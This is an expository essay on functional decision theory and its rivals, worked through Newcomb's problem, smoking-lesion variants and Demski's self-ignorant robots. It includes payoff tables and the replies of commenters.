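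The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply do(act = *a*), the agent takes a diagram of what depends on what, sets the act to *a*, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. In CDT, the diagram G contains only causal arrows. In FDT, it also has arrows from mathematical functions to the things that compute or model them. FDT(P, G, *x*) is a variable that stands for whatever FDT returns when given the agent's beliefs P, her diagram G and her observation *x*. FDT is therefore defined in terms of its own output, but this causes no trouble, because the agent needs only a name for her output, not its value.

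FDT also treats observations differently from CDT, under which an agent updates her probabilities on what she sees and then considers her acts. An FDT agent treats the observation as one of the inputs to the function, so it determines which output she is setting. Suppose she faces transparent boxes and sees the million. She asks what would have happened if FDT had returned "take both" on the input "full". The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left box B empty, so she leaves the $1,000, as she would under policy-level EDT.

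In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that FDT doesn't fit the shared formula. His example is an agent who refuses to pay a blackmailer. FDT rates refusing highly because a blackmailer who expected a refusal would probably have left her alone. But if the blackmailer had left her alone, she would have nothing to refuse, so that scenario can't be what would happen if she refused. Schwarz recommends describing the supposition as "FDT returns *a*" and dropping any claim about what would happen if she did *a*.

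This seems right, but it undermines little in FDT except a claimed mathematical result. Joyce proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will maximize expected utility, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the proof carries over to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires that whatever the agent supposes is true in the scenario she imagines when she supposes it.

The formula evaluates one act for one input. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses a whole policy. They use the simpler version because they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents, such as the two-button problem.

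### One box, and a cigarette

Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. In Newcomb's problem, her diagram has one arrow from her decision function to her act and another from the function to the prediction. She evaluates each possible output of the function. If it returns "one box", she takes one box and box B is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If it returns "both boxes", box B is full with probability 0.01 and the expected payoff is $11,000, so Fiona takes one box.

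EDT gives the same two numbers, but Fiona gets them by treating the prediction as something that depends on her function.

Fiona has no reason to change her mind at the last moment and take both boxes for the extra $1,000, even though she knows that she will take one box and is therefore 99% sure that the million is there. To evaluate taking both, she has to suppose that her function returns "both boxes", and in that scenario box B is probably empty.

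A causal decision theorist will say that Fiona should hold the contents of the box fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Schwarz replies that CDT involves nothing so strange. When a CDT agent imagines taking one box, she can also imagine that her decision function recommends it, while keeping the contents of the box as they are. That scenario is possible if the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, so the calculator comparison counts against CDT only when the predictor can't be wrong.

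Fiona needs a different diagram for the smoking lesion, in which her function has an arrow to her act but none to the lesion or the cancer. Her risk of cancer is therefore 50% whatever the function returns. If everyone enjoys smoking, her options have the same values as under CDT, and she smokes.

In the paper's own, more precise calculation, people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, people without it value it at −$1, and Fiona can't tell which group she is in. She might be running either of two calculations, FDT with a liking for smoking or FDT without one, and the lesion determines which of them controls her act. Suppose she has the liking. Changing her calculation's output from "refrain" to "smoke" makes a difference only if she has the lesion, so the change is worth *p* × $1,000, where *p* is her probability of having it. If *p* is 50% and people without the liking refrain, smoking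 is worth $500,500 and refraining $500,000.

Policy-level EDT gave the same two values, but only under the independence proviso, which FDT doesn't need. Even if smokers' decisions reveal the lesion, Fiona ignores this when she compares her options, because the lesion doesn't depend on her function.

The claimed asymmetry between the cases is that the predictor based her forecast on a model of the agent's decision, while the lesion doesn't model anything. When Fiona supposes that her function has a different output, she also supposes changes in her own act, the acts of any copies, any forecast that accurately models her function, and whatever follows from these. She holds fixed whether she has the lesion, how often the lesion causes cancer, how reliable the predictor is, and the fact that she follows FDT. Gibbard and Harper's translation between the two problems leaves out the arrows from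 her function, so Fiona can take one box and smoke without contradicting herself.

The asymmetry comes from the diagram, though, not the formula, and someone has to draw the diagram before the calculation can begin. If that person drew an arrow from Fiona's function to the lesion, FDT would advise her to refrain. The stories make it fairly clear where the arrows go in these two cases, but it would be harder to decide where to draw them if a predictor only sorted people into categories.

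Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the smoking case "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone followed EDT and refrained, smoking wouldn't be correlated with the lesion. To preserve the correlation, the EDT agent has to live among people who decide differently from her, and she can't know that they do.

### A fixed function is not a promise

Yudkowsky and Soares call the function "fixed" because, like a sum, it has one answer for a given input. Fiona need not have adopted a rule earlier and stuck to it, as Gauthier's agent does with her commitments. She may never have heard of the boxes before today. A predictor who understands FDT can still work out what the function returns in this situation, which is enough to make the forecast depend on that output. Fiona ends up acting as she would have bound herself to act, without having to bind herself.

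*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an online post, recasts these theories as "cooperating with your past self". It argues that people will find the recommendations less absurd if they treat this cooperation as a consideration outside decision theory. This description may not always match what FDT recommends. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, no past self could have gained from a commitment, but FDT still recommends taking one box, provided the forecast came from an accurate model of the agent's function.

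### Are desires part of the function?

Lighting a cigarette reveals that Fiona likes smoking and therefore has the lesion. Whether this should affect her choice depends on what counts as the function and what counts as its input.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat FDT as a single function that takes the agent's utilities as input, along with her beliefs and her diagram. Yudkowsky's earlier paper distinguishes algorithms from computations. "Multiply by three" is an algorithm, which gives different answers for different inputs, while 678 × 987 is a computation, which has only one answer. FDT applied to someone who likes smoking is therefore a different computation from FDT applied to someone who doesn't. Fiona sets the answer to her own computation. Her smoking reveals which computation she was running, but the lesion determined that, not her choice.

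One could also count desires as part of the function, so that people with different tastes run different functions. Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss this reading, but their definitions imply that Fiona still smokes if she supposes that one particular function, the one that includes a liking for smoking, returns "smoke". This is because what that function returns is no evidence about who is running it.

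But Fiona doesn't know which function she is running. She might instead suppose that "my function, whichever it is, returns 'smoke'". Only the function with the liking for smoking returns this, so if she treats the supposition as evidence about which function she is running, it implies that she has the lesion. Smoking is then worth 11,000 and refraining 990,000, so she refrains, as she would under EDT.

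FDT as defined avoids this result because the agent intervenes on a specific variable and doesn't treat her output as evidence. But Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope to replace the intervention with an ordinary conditional probability, which would give an evidential version of FDT. In that version, much would depend on whether the agent conditioned on the output of a particular function or of "my function".

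### Supposing something impossible

A function returns only one output for a given input. If FDT returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, it is logically impossible for it to return "both boxes" there, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal anything but 7336. Yet Fiona has to evaluate both outputs, so she has to suppose that the function returns an output it can't return. Philosophers call such a supposition counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of this reasoning.

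A variant called FDT′ might avoid the problem. An agent following FDT′ asks what would happen if she made her decisions using a different function. She works out how well she would do with each function on a list and copies the best one. She could have used a different function, so the question doesn't ask her to suppose anything impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject FDT′ because of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has modelled the function the agent really uses, which they call *d*. If the agent imagines using another function while the forecast of *d* stays the same, the contents of box B also stay the same, and she has no reason to leave the $1,000. To get the one-boxing answer, she must imagine that the predictor forecasts as if *d* behaved like the other function. She is then imagining *d* with an output it doesn't have, which is the kind of supposition FDT′ was meant to avoid.

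This argument may be too hasty. The agent could have used a different function all along, in which case the predictor would have examined that function instead. Schwarz proposes a similar supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Agents of that kind could exist, and he doesn't see why it should matter whether they follow FDT.

His proposal would work for Newcomb's problem but would change FDT elsewhere. Suppose an agent on the other side of the universe happens to run the same function as Fiona. If Fiona had been a different kind of agent, the distant one would presumably have stayed as it was, so Fiona would lose her reason to cooperate with it. In the smoking case, it is also unclear whether Fiona would have had the lesion if she had been the kind of agent who smokes. The lesion makes people that kind of agent, so the proposal needs a rule about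 how far back to trace the supposed difference. FDT traces it back only to the function's output.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture, an open question when they wrote, were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably impossible. But mathematicians can do this because they don't know which is impossible. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Fermat's Last Theorem. Before it was proved, people could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false, but now assuming it is false leads to a visible contradiction. An agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do is in the same position as those earlier mathematicians. Fiona isn't, because when she asks what would happen if FDT returned "both boxes", she is already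 almost certain that it returns "one box".

Schwarz makes three further objections:

- Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT returned "both boxes", then box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars, or a round square.
- The agent's probabilities would no longer be coherent. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out.
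- It is unclear what else she should hold fixed. If FDT gave a different answer to this problem, would it still give the same answers to others? If not, she might choose an act here because of the advantages of a different act in some unrelated problem.

The third objection seems the most damaging in practice. One could avoid the first two by forbidding the agent to draw certain inferences, but the third is about which inferences she should draw, and her choice depends on that.

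### Attempts to make it precise

Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to formalize UDT. One uses a diagram, as FDT later did. But a detailed model of the world contains molecules rather than algorithms, so the agent would need a way to tell which physical processes run her algorithm, even if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it.

Finding exact copies would not be enough either, because an opponent who makes the same choice as her 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise also depends on her function. So does anyone who acts on a rough idea of how she will behave. In 2010 Yudkowsky dealt with fallible predictors by drawing an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast, which he admitted was "somewhat ad-hoc".

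The other attempt replaces the diagram with a search for proofs. The agent has descriptions of its own algorithm and of the environment, both written as programs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof that some policy leads to each, and adopts the first policy for which it finds one. In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, the best outcome is $1,001,000, but the agent finds no proof that either choice leads to it. The next best is $1,000,000. The agent can prove that taking one box leads to it, so it takes one box.

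The proof method has its own version of Schwarz's first objection. Suppose that a program always outputs "low" and that "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program doesn't output "medium", and it follows logically that if it did, the outcome would be worth 3. The search may therefore report "medium" as the program's best policy.

Soares and Fallenstein report an argument by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that this can't happen when the proof-searching agent evaluates itself. If the agent could prove that it won't adopt some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome. It would then adopt the policy, which contradicts the first proof. So as long as arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists.

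The method still has serious limits. It requires an unlimited ability to determine which proofs exist, and it fails when chance affects the outcome, because the agent then can't prove what a policy will lead to. The obvious repair, using probabilities conditional on the algorithm returning a given policy, fails when the algorithm returns a different one. The condition then has probability zero, so the conditional probability is undefined, as it can be for EDT.

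Being good at prediction can also make the agent worse off. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to no more than 10, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human playing against the agent writes 9 if she knows it can predict her choice. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

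The 2017 paper doesn't solve these problems. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has an accurate diagram of what depends on her function, just as CDT assumes that she has a causal one. They call inferring such diagrams from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT. CDT is in a better position because Pearl had already developed methods for inferring causal diagrams from data, and the paper offers no counterpart for functions. So FDT had a clear formula by 2018, but its users still had to judge for themselves what depends on an agent's decision.

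### How the theories compare

Policy-level EDT and FDT agree on most of the cases so far, but they reach their answers differently. For the smoking lesion, Newcomb's Soda and XOR blackmail, the policy-level entries in the table assume that the agent's choice of policy gives no evidence about the lesion, the soda or the termites. FDT doesn't require this assumption, but its answers depend on drawing the diagram correctly. In Death in Damascus, for example, the diagram must show that Death's appointment depends on an accurate forecast of the agent's decision. FDT then recommends staying, because fleeing would only add the cost of the journey.

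| Case | CDT | Act-level EDT | Policy-level EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take only box B | Take only box B | Take only box B |
| Prisoners' dilemma with a twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain, unless she knows her own desire well enough | Smoke if the desire comes | Smoke |
| Newcomb's Soda | Vanilla | Chocolate | Vanilla | Vanilla |
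| Psychopath button | Either, after deliberation | Don't press | Press only if the policy is no evidence of psychopathy | Don't press, unless psychopathy bypasses his reasoning |
| Murder lesion | Either, after deliberation | Don't shoot | Shoot only if the policy is no evidence of the lesion | Shoot, if the lesion works by overriding her reasoning |
| Death in Damascus | No stable answer | Stay | Stay | Stay |
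| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, box B full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take only box B | Take only box B |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

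## Agents that do not know what they want

Yudkowsky and Soares advised philosophers to abandon the smoking lesion because its correlation disappears if everyone follows EDT and refrains from smoking. Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, makes the same objection and then tries to repair the case. (A "steelman" is the strongest version of an argument one doubts.) In the repaired version, all the agents follow the same decision rule. Some want to smoke and some don't, but none knows which kind it is.

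Demski had suspected that EDT, applied to policies, could handle every case that seemed to need causal reasoning. In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent who chooses her policy before the letter arrives refuses to pay, just as a CDT agent does, although the case had looked like the best argument for CDT. The repaired smoking case, however, looked like an exception.

### Robots with hidden tastes

Suppose there are two types of robot, in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers gain 10 from smoking, and the others lose 1 because they have to pay for something to smoke. Destruction costs any robot 100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but they can't see the list and don't know their own type.

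| | Smokes | Refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover, if the hunter destroys it | −90 | −100 |
| Smoke-lover, if the hunter spares it | +10 | 0 |
| Other robot, if the hunter destroys it | −101 | −100 |
| Other robot, if the hunter spares it | −1 | 0 |

The second and third rows never happen, since the hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers and no other robots. They still matter because a robot that doesn't know its type has to consider both being destroyed and being spared, and it values both outcomes according to its own preferences.

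Demski's robots can act on their tastes without knowing them. Each robot has two parts. The first is a world-model, which holds the robot's probabilities and, under CDT, its causal beliefs. The second combines those probabilities with the robot's utility function and picks an act. The world-model contains no information about the utility function and receives none while the second part is calculating. A robot can therefore learn about its tastes only from what it does.

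This design blocks the tickle defence, which requires the agent to know her own desires well enough. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) allows that she might learn them by watching herself deliberate, as Huttegger's agent does, but the robots can't learn their desires that way either.

### How often the robots smoke

For EDT the important number is the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it smokes. To keep this number defined even if no robot wants to smoke, Demski has each robot try smoking at random with some small probability ε. Let ε be 1%. A smoke-lover that follows EDT then compares

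V(smoking) = 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smokes)

V(refraining) = −100 × P(smoke-lover | refrains)

Smoking is better only if it raises the robot's probability of being a smoke-lover by less than ten percentage points. Robots that aren't smoke-lovers have no reason to smoke, so they smoke only at random, 1% of the time.

Suppose the smoke-lovers also smoke only at random. Smoking is then no evidence that a robot is a smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover values smoking at −40 and refraining at −50, and the smoke-lovers will want to smoke more. If instead 99% of them smoke, a robot that smokes is almost certainly a smoke-lover. Smoking is then worth −89 and refraining is worth −1, so they will want to stop. The only stable smoking rate is somewhere in between.

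At that rate, about 75 of the 5,000 smoke-lovers in a population of 10,000 robots smoke, along with 50 of the 5,000 others. A robot that smokes therefore has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, and smoking is worth 10 − 60 = −50. Almost exactly half of the robots that refrain are smoke-lovers, so refraining is worth about −50 too. The smoke-lovers are therefore indifferent between smoking and refraining, and Demski imagines that a little noise in their calculations makes them smoke at just the rate that keeps them indifferent.

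A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* worked out the general case and checked it with a simulation. Let *n* be the share of smoke-lovers and *k* the number of times more often they smoke than the others. In the stable state, smoking has to raise the probability of being a smoke-lover from *n* to *n* + 0.1:

*kn* / (*kn* + 1 − *n*) = *n* + 0.1

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = 1 + 1/(9*n* − 10*n*²)

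With *n* = 0.5 this is 1.5. The formula holds only when *n* is below 0.9, because above that smoking can't raise the probability by ten points. When *n* is above 0.9, a fraction 10 − 9/*n* of the smoke-lovers can smoke. If 95% of robots are smoke-lovers, about 53% of those smoke.

A smoke-lover that follows CDT assumes a 50% chance of being destroyed whether or not it smokes. Smoking is then worth −40 and refraining −50, so it smokes. The hunter destroys it anyway, and it ends up with −90. Smoke-lovers that follow EDT average −99.85, because they give up nearly all the pleasure of smoking and the hunter still destroys them all.

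### Choosing a policy at birth

In the human population of the earlier sections, choosing a policy helped because the agent could choose before she knew whether she would feel a desire to smoke. Demski tries the same thing with the robots by having each one choose its policy with EDT as soon as it exists. This changes nothing, because a robot has the same beliefs then as it will have later, so there is no earlier point at which it knew less.

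The robot's utility function is also in place at birth, and it influences which policy the robot picks. If smoke-lovers choose the policy "smoke" more often than others, choosing it is evidence of being a smoke-lover, just as smoking was. The values and the stable rate are the same as before. The independence proviso for policy-level EDT fails.

A designer who picks a policy before giving the robots any tastes could choose "smoke if you turn out to like it". This would be the designer's choice rather than the robot's, because the robot would not yet have a utility function by which to judge the policy. Demski claims only that no more ignorant standpoint would help, which allows for this case. Commenters also asked whether a robot could escape the problem by replacing its own decision procedure, which raises the question of what the replacement would reveal.

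### Self-ignorance as an argument for causal reasoning

Demski uses the robots to support a more general argument for CDT. The first step is that CDT and EDT can disagree only when some cause of the act is hidden from the agent. Demski stated this step a few months later in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*.

The second step compares how EDT and CDT handle a hidden cause. An agent following EDT treats her act as evidence about the cause, while one following CDT ignores this evidence, which would be worthless if she already knew the cause. On this view, CDT lets an agent with poor self-knowledge choose as she would with perfect self-knowledge. Demski found this plausible and wondered whether someone could make it precise, perhaps in a form that would persuade even a follower of EDT.

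It works for the robots. A smoke-lover that knew its type would smoke, because smoking gives it −90 and refraining gives it −100. Another robot that knew its type would refrain, because smoking gives it −1 and refraining gives it 0. Under CDT, both types make these same choices without knowing their type. Under EDT, the other robots still refrain, but the smoke-lovers mostly refrain too.

But the argument works here because smoking is worth 10 more than refraining to a smoke-lover whether or not the hunter is coming, so CDT gets the right answer whatever probability it uses. If the better act depended on whether the hunter was coming, ignoring a clue about that might lead CDT to choose the worse act.

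### A robot that should smoke only if it is doomed

Johannes Treutlein made this point in a comment on Demski's post, using new payoffs. The robots no longer care whether they live or die. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy, but the smoke-lover then becomes terribly sick and loses 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. The other robots always hate smoking. As before, the hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers and no other robots.

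| | Smokes | Refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover, if the hunter destroys it | +10 | 0 |
| Smoke-lover, if the hunter spares it | −90 | 0 |
| Other robot, whatever the hunter does | −100 | 0 |

A smoke-lover that knew its type would know that it was about to die, and would smoke. Under CDT, a smoke-lover that does not know its type gives itself a 50% chance of being one, so smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and it refrains. Under EDT, it reasons that only a smoke-lover could have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover. Smoking is then worth about +10, so it smokes.

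Treutlein takes this to be a counterexample to CDT, and adds that for any agent who isn't certain of being a smoke-lover, there are some payoffs for which CDT goes wrong in this way. At the least, the case shows that CDT doesn't reliably choose what an agent who knew its own preferences would choose.

EDT may not succeed, though, if the robots still smoke at random 1% of the time. Suppose smoke-lovers smoke only at random. A robot that smokes is then equally likely to be either type, so smoking is worth −40 under EDT as well, and the smoke-lovers go on refraining. EDT favours smoking only when a robot that smokes has more than a 90% chance of being a smoke-lover. If the two types are equally common, smoke-lovers must already smoke more than nine times as often as the others. Treutlein's reasoning avoids this problem by considering what each type would have a reason to do, but that doesn't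 apply to robots that smoke at random.

### One type's tastes and another type's chances

Treutlein also offers a diagnosis that covers both versions. When a smoke-lover works out what smoking is worth, it allows for the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover, but values that possibility by a smoke-lover's tastes, which it wouldn't have if the possibility were true. The calculation therefore combines probabilities that reflect uncertainty about its type with utilities that come from its actual type, and these belong to different states of knowledge. This mismatch also lets the two types act differently, which makes their actions informative.

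According to Treutlein, an agent who didn't know her own utility function would normally use each type's utilities for the case in which she is that type. Both types would then make the same calculation and get the same answer, so their acts would not be evidence of their type and the problem would disappear.

That is correct, but with this solution the robots no longer act on their own tastes, only on an average of what they might want. With Demski's payoffs, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and refraining is worth −50, so all the robots smoke, including those that dislike it. With Treutlein's payoffs, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 and refraining is worth 0, so none of them smoke, including those that would have gained by it. This may be the best an agent can do if she has no access to her desires, but it is far from what most people mean by acting on a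 preference.

### The magic sword

Another commenter thought that CDT was right to refrain in Treutlein's version and retold it to show why. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, and nobody is sure which kind she is. A magic sword guides good people to heroic deeds and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. A good person values taking the sword at 10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil, and leaving it at 0. An evil person sees nothing to gain in either case. The good person's figures are the same as those for Treutlein's smoke-lover, and the evil person's differ slightly from those for Treutlein's other type.

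If a good person thinks that most people are evil, it seems sensible for her to leave the sword alone. CDT also recommends this unless she is more than 90% confident that she is good. The commenter accepts that a real person might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding the sword and conclude that she was good. But the robots feel no such tickle. The commenter finds the case for leaving the sword intuitively very strong for people who could learn about themselves only from their actual decisions.

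The story makes refraining look more reasonable, but perhaps partly because we imagine that evil people in the kingdom also take the sword. Evil people have nothing to gain by taking it, so if people act only for reasons, everyone who takes it is good. If everyone in the kingdom follows EDT and reasons this way, the good people take the sword and gain 10, and the evil people leave it. If everyone follows CDT and half of them are evil, nobody takes it or gains anything.

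Much of this exchange tests theories against verdicts on particular payoff tables. *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) objects to this method and cites Demski's post as an example. It says a strong feeling that one should smoke isn't a reason to smoke. The feeling can help someone find a reason, such as that decisions aren't about managing the news, but that reason has to be convincing without the feeling. The objection seems fair when applied to the sword story, which adds a vivid setting but no new reason. It is less fair to Demski, who argues that an agent should choose as she would if she knew herself. But that principle supports CDT for the first set of payoffs and counts against it for the second.

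### A rule that tried to get both right

Demski called Treutlein's example excellent and looked for a rule that would make the robots smoke in both versions. It should use what an act reveals about the agent without treating the act as a way of changing it. Demski's proposal, for choices between two acts, was to choose the act with the larger "gain". The agent first supposes that she does *a* and updates her beliefs about herself. Holding those beliefs fixed, she then asks how much better *a* is than the other act, *b*:

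Gain(*a*) = E(U | *a*) − E(U | *a*, do(*b*))

With the original payoffs, a smoke-lover's gain is +10 for smoking and −10 for refraining, whatever it believes, so it smokes. With Treutlein's payoffs, if smoking proves the robot is a smoke-lover, the gain from smoking is again +10. Demski thought the gain from refraining would be 0, which would have given the answer he wanted.

Treutlein pointed out that it is larger. Let *r* be the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it refrains. If it is one, refraining costs it 10. If it isn't, refraining saves it from what a smoke-lover's tastes count as a loss of 90. So

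Gain(refraining) = −10*r* + 90 × (1 − *r*) = 90 − 100*r*

This is more than 10 whenever *r* is below 0.8. If there are equal numbers of each type, and smoke-lovers are at least as likely to smoke as the others, *r* can't exceed 0.5. The gain from refraining is then at least 40, so the robot refrains. Demski conceded the point. Treutlein also noted that the rule is close to Wedgwood's benchmark theory. When there are two acts, the benchmark score is half the gain, so the two rules always agree.

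Demski also saw a similarity to Jeffrey's ratifiability test, which does somewhat better. With the original payoffs, only smoking is ratifiable, because a smoke-lover that had decided to refrain would still prefer to smoke. With Treutlein's payoffs, both options are ratifiable. A smoke-lover that has decided to smoke is sure of its type and still prefers to smoke, while one that has decided to refrain assigns at most a 50% probability to being a smoke-lover and still prefers to refrain. So the test allows the right answer in both versions but requires it only in the first.

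### What FDT would seem to recommend

FDT belongs to a family of theories that its proponents call logical decision theory. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* counts a problem as Newcomblike if the agent's goals correlate with other facts about her, which is true of the robots. But classifying the problem as Newcomblike doesn't determine what the robots should do, and neither Demski nor the commenters work out FDT's answer. The following is an inference from how Yudkowsky and Soares treat the smoking lesion.

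The hunter's list depends on what the robots want, not on a prediction of what they would decide. FDT's diagram should therefore have no arrow from a robot's decision function to the list, and a smoke-lover should treat its chance of being on the list as fixed at 50%. If the smoke-lover also supposes that its function controls its act whichever type it is, it gets the same numbers as CDT, so it smokes with Demski's payoffs and refrains with Treutlein's.

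Yudkowsky and Soares also give the finer calculation, in which the lesion determines which of two computations controls the agent. For the robots, this means that a smoke-lover's computation controls only the acts of smoke-lovers. If it returns "smoke", the smoke-lovers smoke and the others still refrain.

| | If the computation returns "smoke" | If it returns "refrain" |
|---|---|---|
| Demski's payoffs | 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50 |
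| Treutlein's payoffs | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5 | 0 |

On this calculation the smoke-lover smokes in both versions, as it would if it knew its type. It does so whether or not other smoke-lovers already smoke, whereas under EDT it smokes only if they do.

This result is better than any other rule produces, but it may depend on information the robot should not have. The robot has to set the output of the smoke-lover's computation and leave the other one alone. To pick out the right computation, it seems to need the fact that its world-model lacks. A defender could reply that the part of the robot that chooses contains the utility function, and that the robot needs nothing else to identify its own computation. It is hard to say whether that counts as knowing what it wants, because Demski's description was not meant to settle the question.

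One commenter on *Counterfactuals Smoking Lesion vs Newcomb's*, an online post that compares the two problems, argues that a procedure with a disposition to smoke isn't FDT, but some other theory that can operate while uncertain about its own dispositions. Such a theory would be useful, since people are often unsure of their own dispositions, but someone would have to specify it first. The objection may be too strict, because Yudkowsky and Soares's own FDT agent, Fiona, can't tell whether she is one of the people who like smoking. It does explain why the two calculations above disagree even though both can be presented as FDT.

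### How bad the design has to be

Demski admits that the robots are badly designed and would have preferred an example that didn't depend on this. The obvious fix for a robot that can't see its own utility function is to give it access to that function rather than a different decision theory. Demski still thought the design was a realistic extrapolation from the AI systems of 2017 and a passable model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

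Suppose instead that each robot gets a reading of its own type that is right 95% of the time. Among robots with a reading of "smoke-lover", 95% are smoke-lovers, so the earlier formula applies with *n* = 0.95. Only about 53% of the smoke-lovers in this group smoke, even though their reading is correct. If the reading is 99% accurate, the figure rises to 91%. EDT's losses shrink as self-knowledge improves, but fairly good self-knowledge doesn't remove them. This supports Lewis's complaint that the tickle defence leaves out agents who are only partly rational.

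Another commenter tried to find an example without the bad design. An agent is considering a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. She thinks it has a 50% chance, but for a cost of 10 she can run a calculation that will change her estimate to either 1% or 99%. She will go ahead only if the answer is 99%. Running the calculation is worth

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5

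Going ahead without running the calculation is worth −450. The commenter claimed that an EDT agent would usually run the calculation but sometimes go ahead without it. Agents who go ahead have usually calculated a 99% chance first, so going ahead is a sign that the chance is 99%, which would make going ahead worth 89.

Demski replied that EDT isn't nearly this bad, because the agent conditions on everything she knows, including that she hasn't run the calculation yet, and agents who act without running it do very poorly. The commenter accepted this, but concluded that the example was still useful for showing that EDT and CDT recommend different actions only when an agent is so badly designed that she forgets whether she has just done a calculation.

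By October 2017 Demski had come to think that the gap hardly mattered for advanced AI. In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, he cites mathematical results on systems that can reason about themselves, and expects that such systems will face no basic barrier to introspection. He grants that philosophers have a reason to distinguish the two theories, since an account of rationality should also cover agents whose introspection fails.

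Demski then added a note to that post withdrawing much of its optimism because of XOR blackmail. In that problem, EDT and CDT disagree even if the agent knows her own mind perfectly. So an agent's ignorance of her own mind can't be the whole argument for causal reasoning, even if it explains what goes wrong with the robots.

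## When the hidden cause acts on the decision rule itself

Yudkowsky and Soares objected that the correlation in the smoking lesion problem disappears if everyone follows EDT and refrains. An EDT agent then can't ask what smoking reveals about people who reason as she does, because none of them smokes. On this view, the problem is ill-posed.

To answer this complaint, a defender of the case has to explain why some people smoke. Demski got smokers by hiding the robots' tastes from the robots themselves. If people do know what they want, the smokers might not follow EDT, or the lesion might influence which decision rule a person follows.

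### An EDT agent among other people

Suppose 100 people in 1,000 follow EDT, half of them have the lesion, and all of them refrain from smoking. The other 900 smoke if and only if they crave it, as in the original population. Of the 450 with the lesion, 360 smoke, and of the 450 without it, 90 smoke. So 80% of smokers have the lesion, compared with about 25% of non-smokers. Smoking is again correlated with the lesion, and an EDT agent who looked only at these two figures would refrain.

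But she also knows that she follows EDT. Half of the people who follow EDT have the lesion, so refraining leaves her probability of having it at 50%. The 80% figure describes people who smoked because they craved it, which wouldn't be her reason. Treutlein (2017), in the discussion of *Did EDT get it right all along?*, makes the same point about studies of smokers. If the people in a study used another decision theory, or hadn't heard the study's results, an EDT agent who takes account of everything she knows doesn't belong in the same group, and she can smoke. Statistics from a mixed population therefore don't apply to an agent who knows how she decides.

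### A lesion that changes how people reason

Neal defends the other repair, in which everyone wants to smoke, knows that smoking is harmless, and knows about the lesion. People differ only in how they reason from these facts, and the lesion makes them more likely to use a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking.

Suppose that half of 1,000 people have the lesion, and that 80% of those with it and 20% of those without it follow CDT and smoke, while the rest follow EDT and refrain. As in the earlier version, 79.4% of smokers and 20.6% of non-smokers get cancer. But here all 1,000 people feel the desire to smoke, so an agent who notices her desire learns nothing about whether she has the lesion.

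| What the lesion acts on | P(lesion) if she feels the desire and smokes | P(lesion) if she feels the desire and refrains | Value of smoking | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 0.8 | 0.8 | 207,000 | 206,000 |
| Decision rule | 0.8 | 0.2 | 207,000 | 794,000 |

The tickle defence fails here because the symptom is reasoning that leads one to smoke, and the agent doesn't know she will reason this way until she has done it. Ahmed's argument that refraining shows only an inclination to follow EDT also fails, because in this population that inclination is a good sign.

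Choosing a policy doesn't help either. The independence proviso fails, as it did for Demski's robots, because the rule that would have determined her act now determines her policy. Since everyone feels the desire, policy-level EDT assigns the same 207,000 and 794,000 and recommends refraining.

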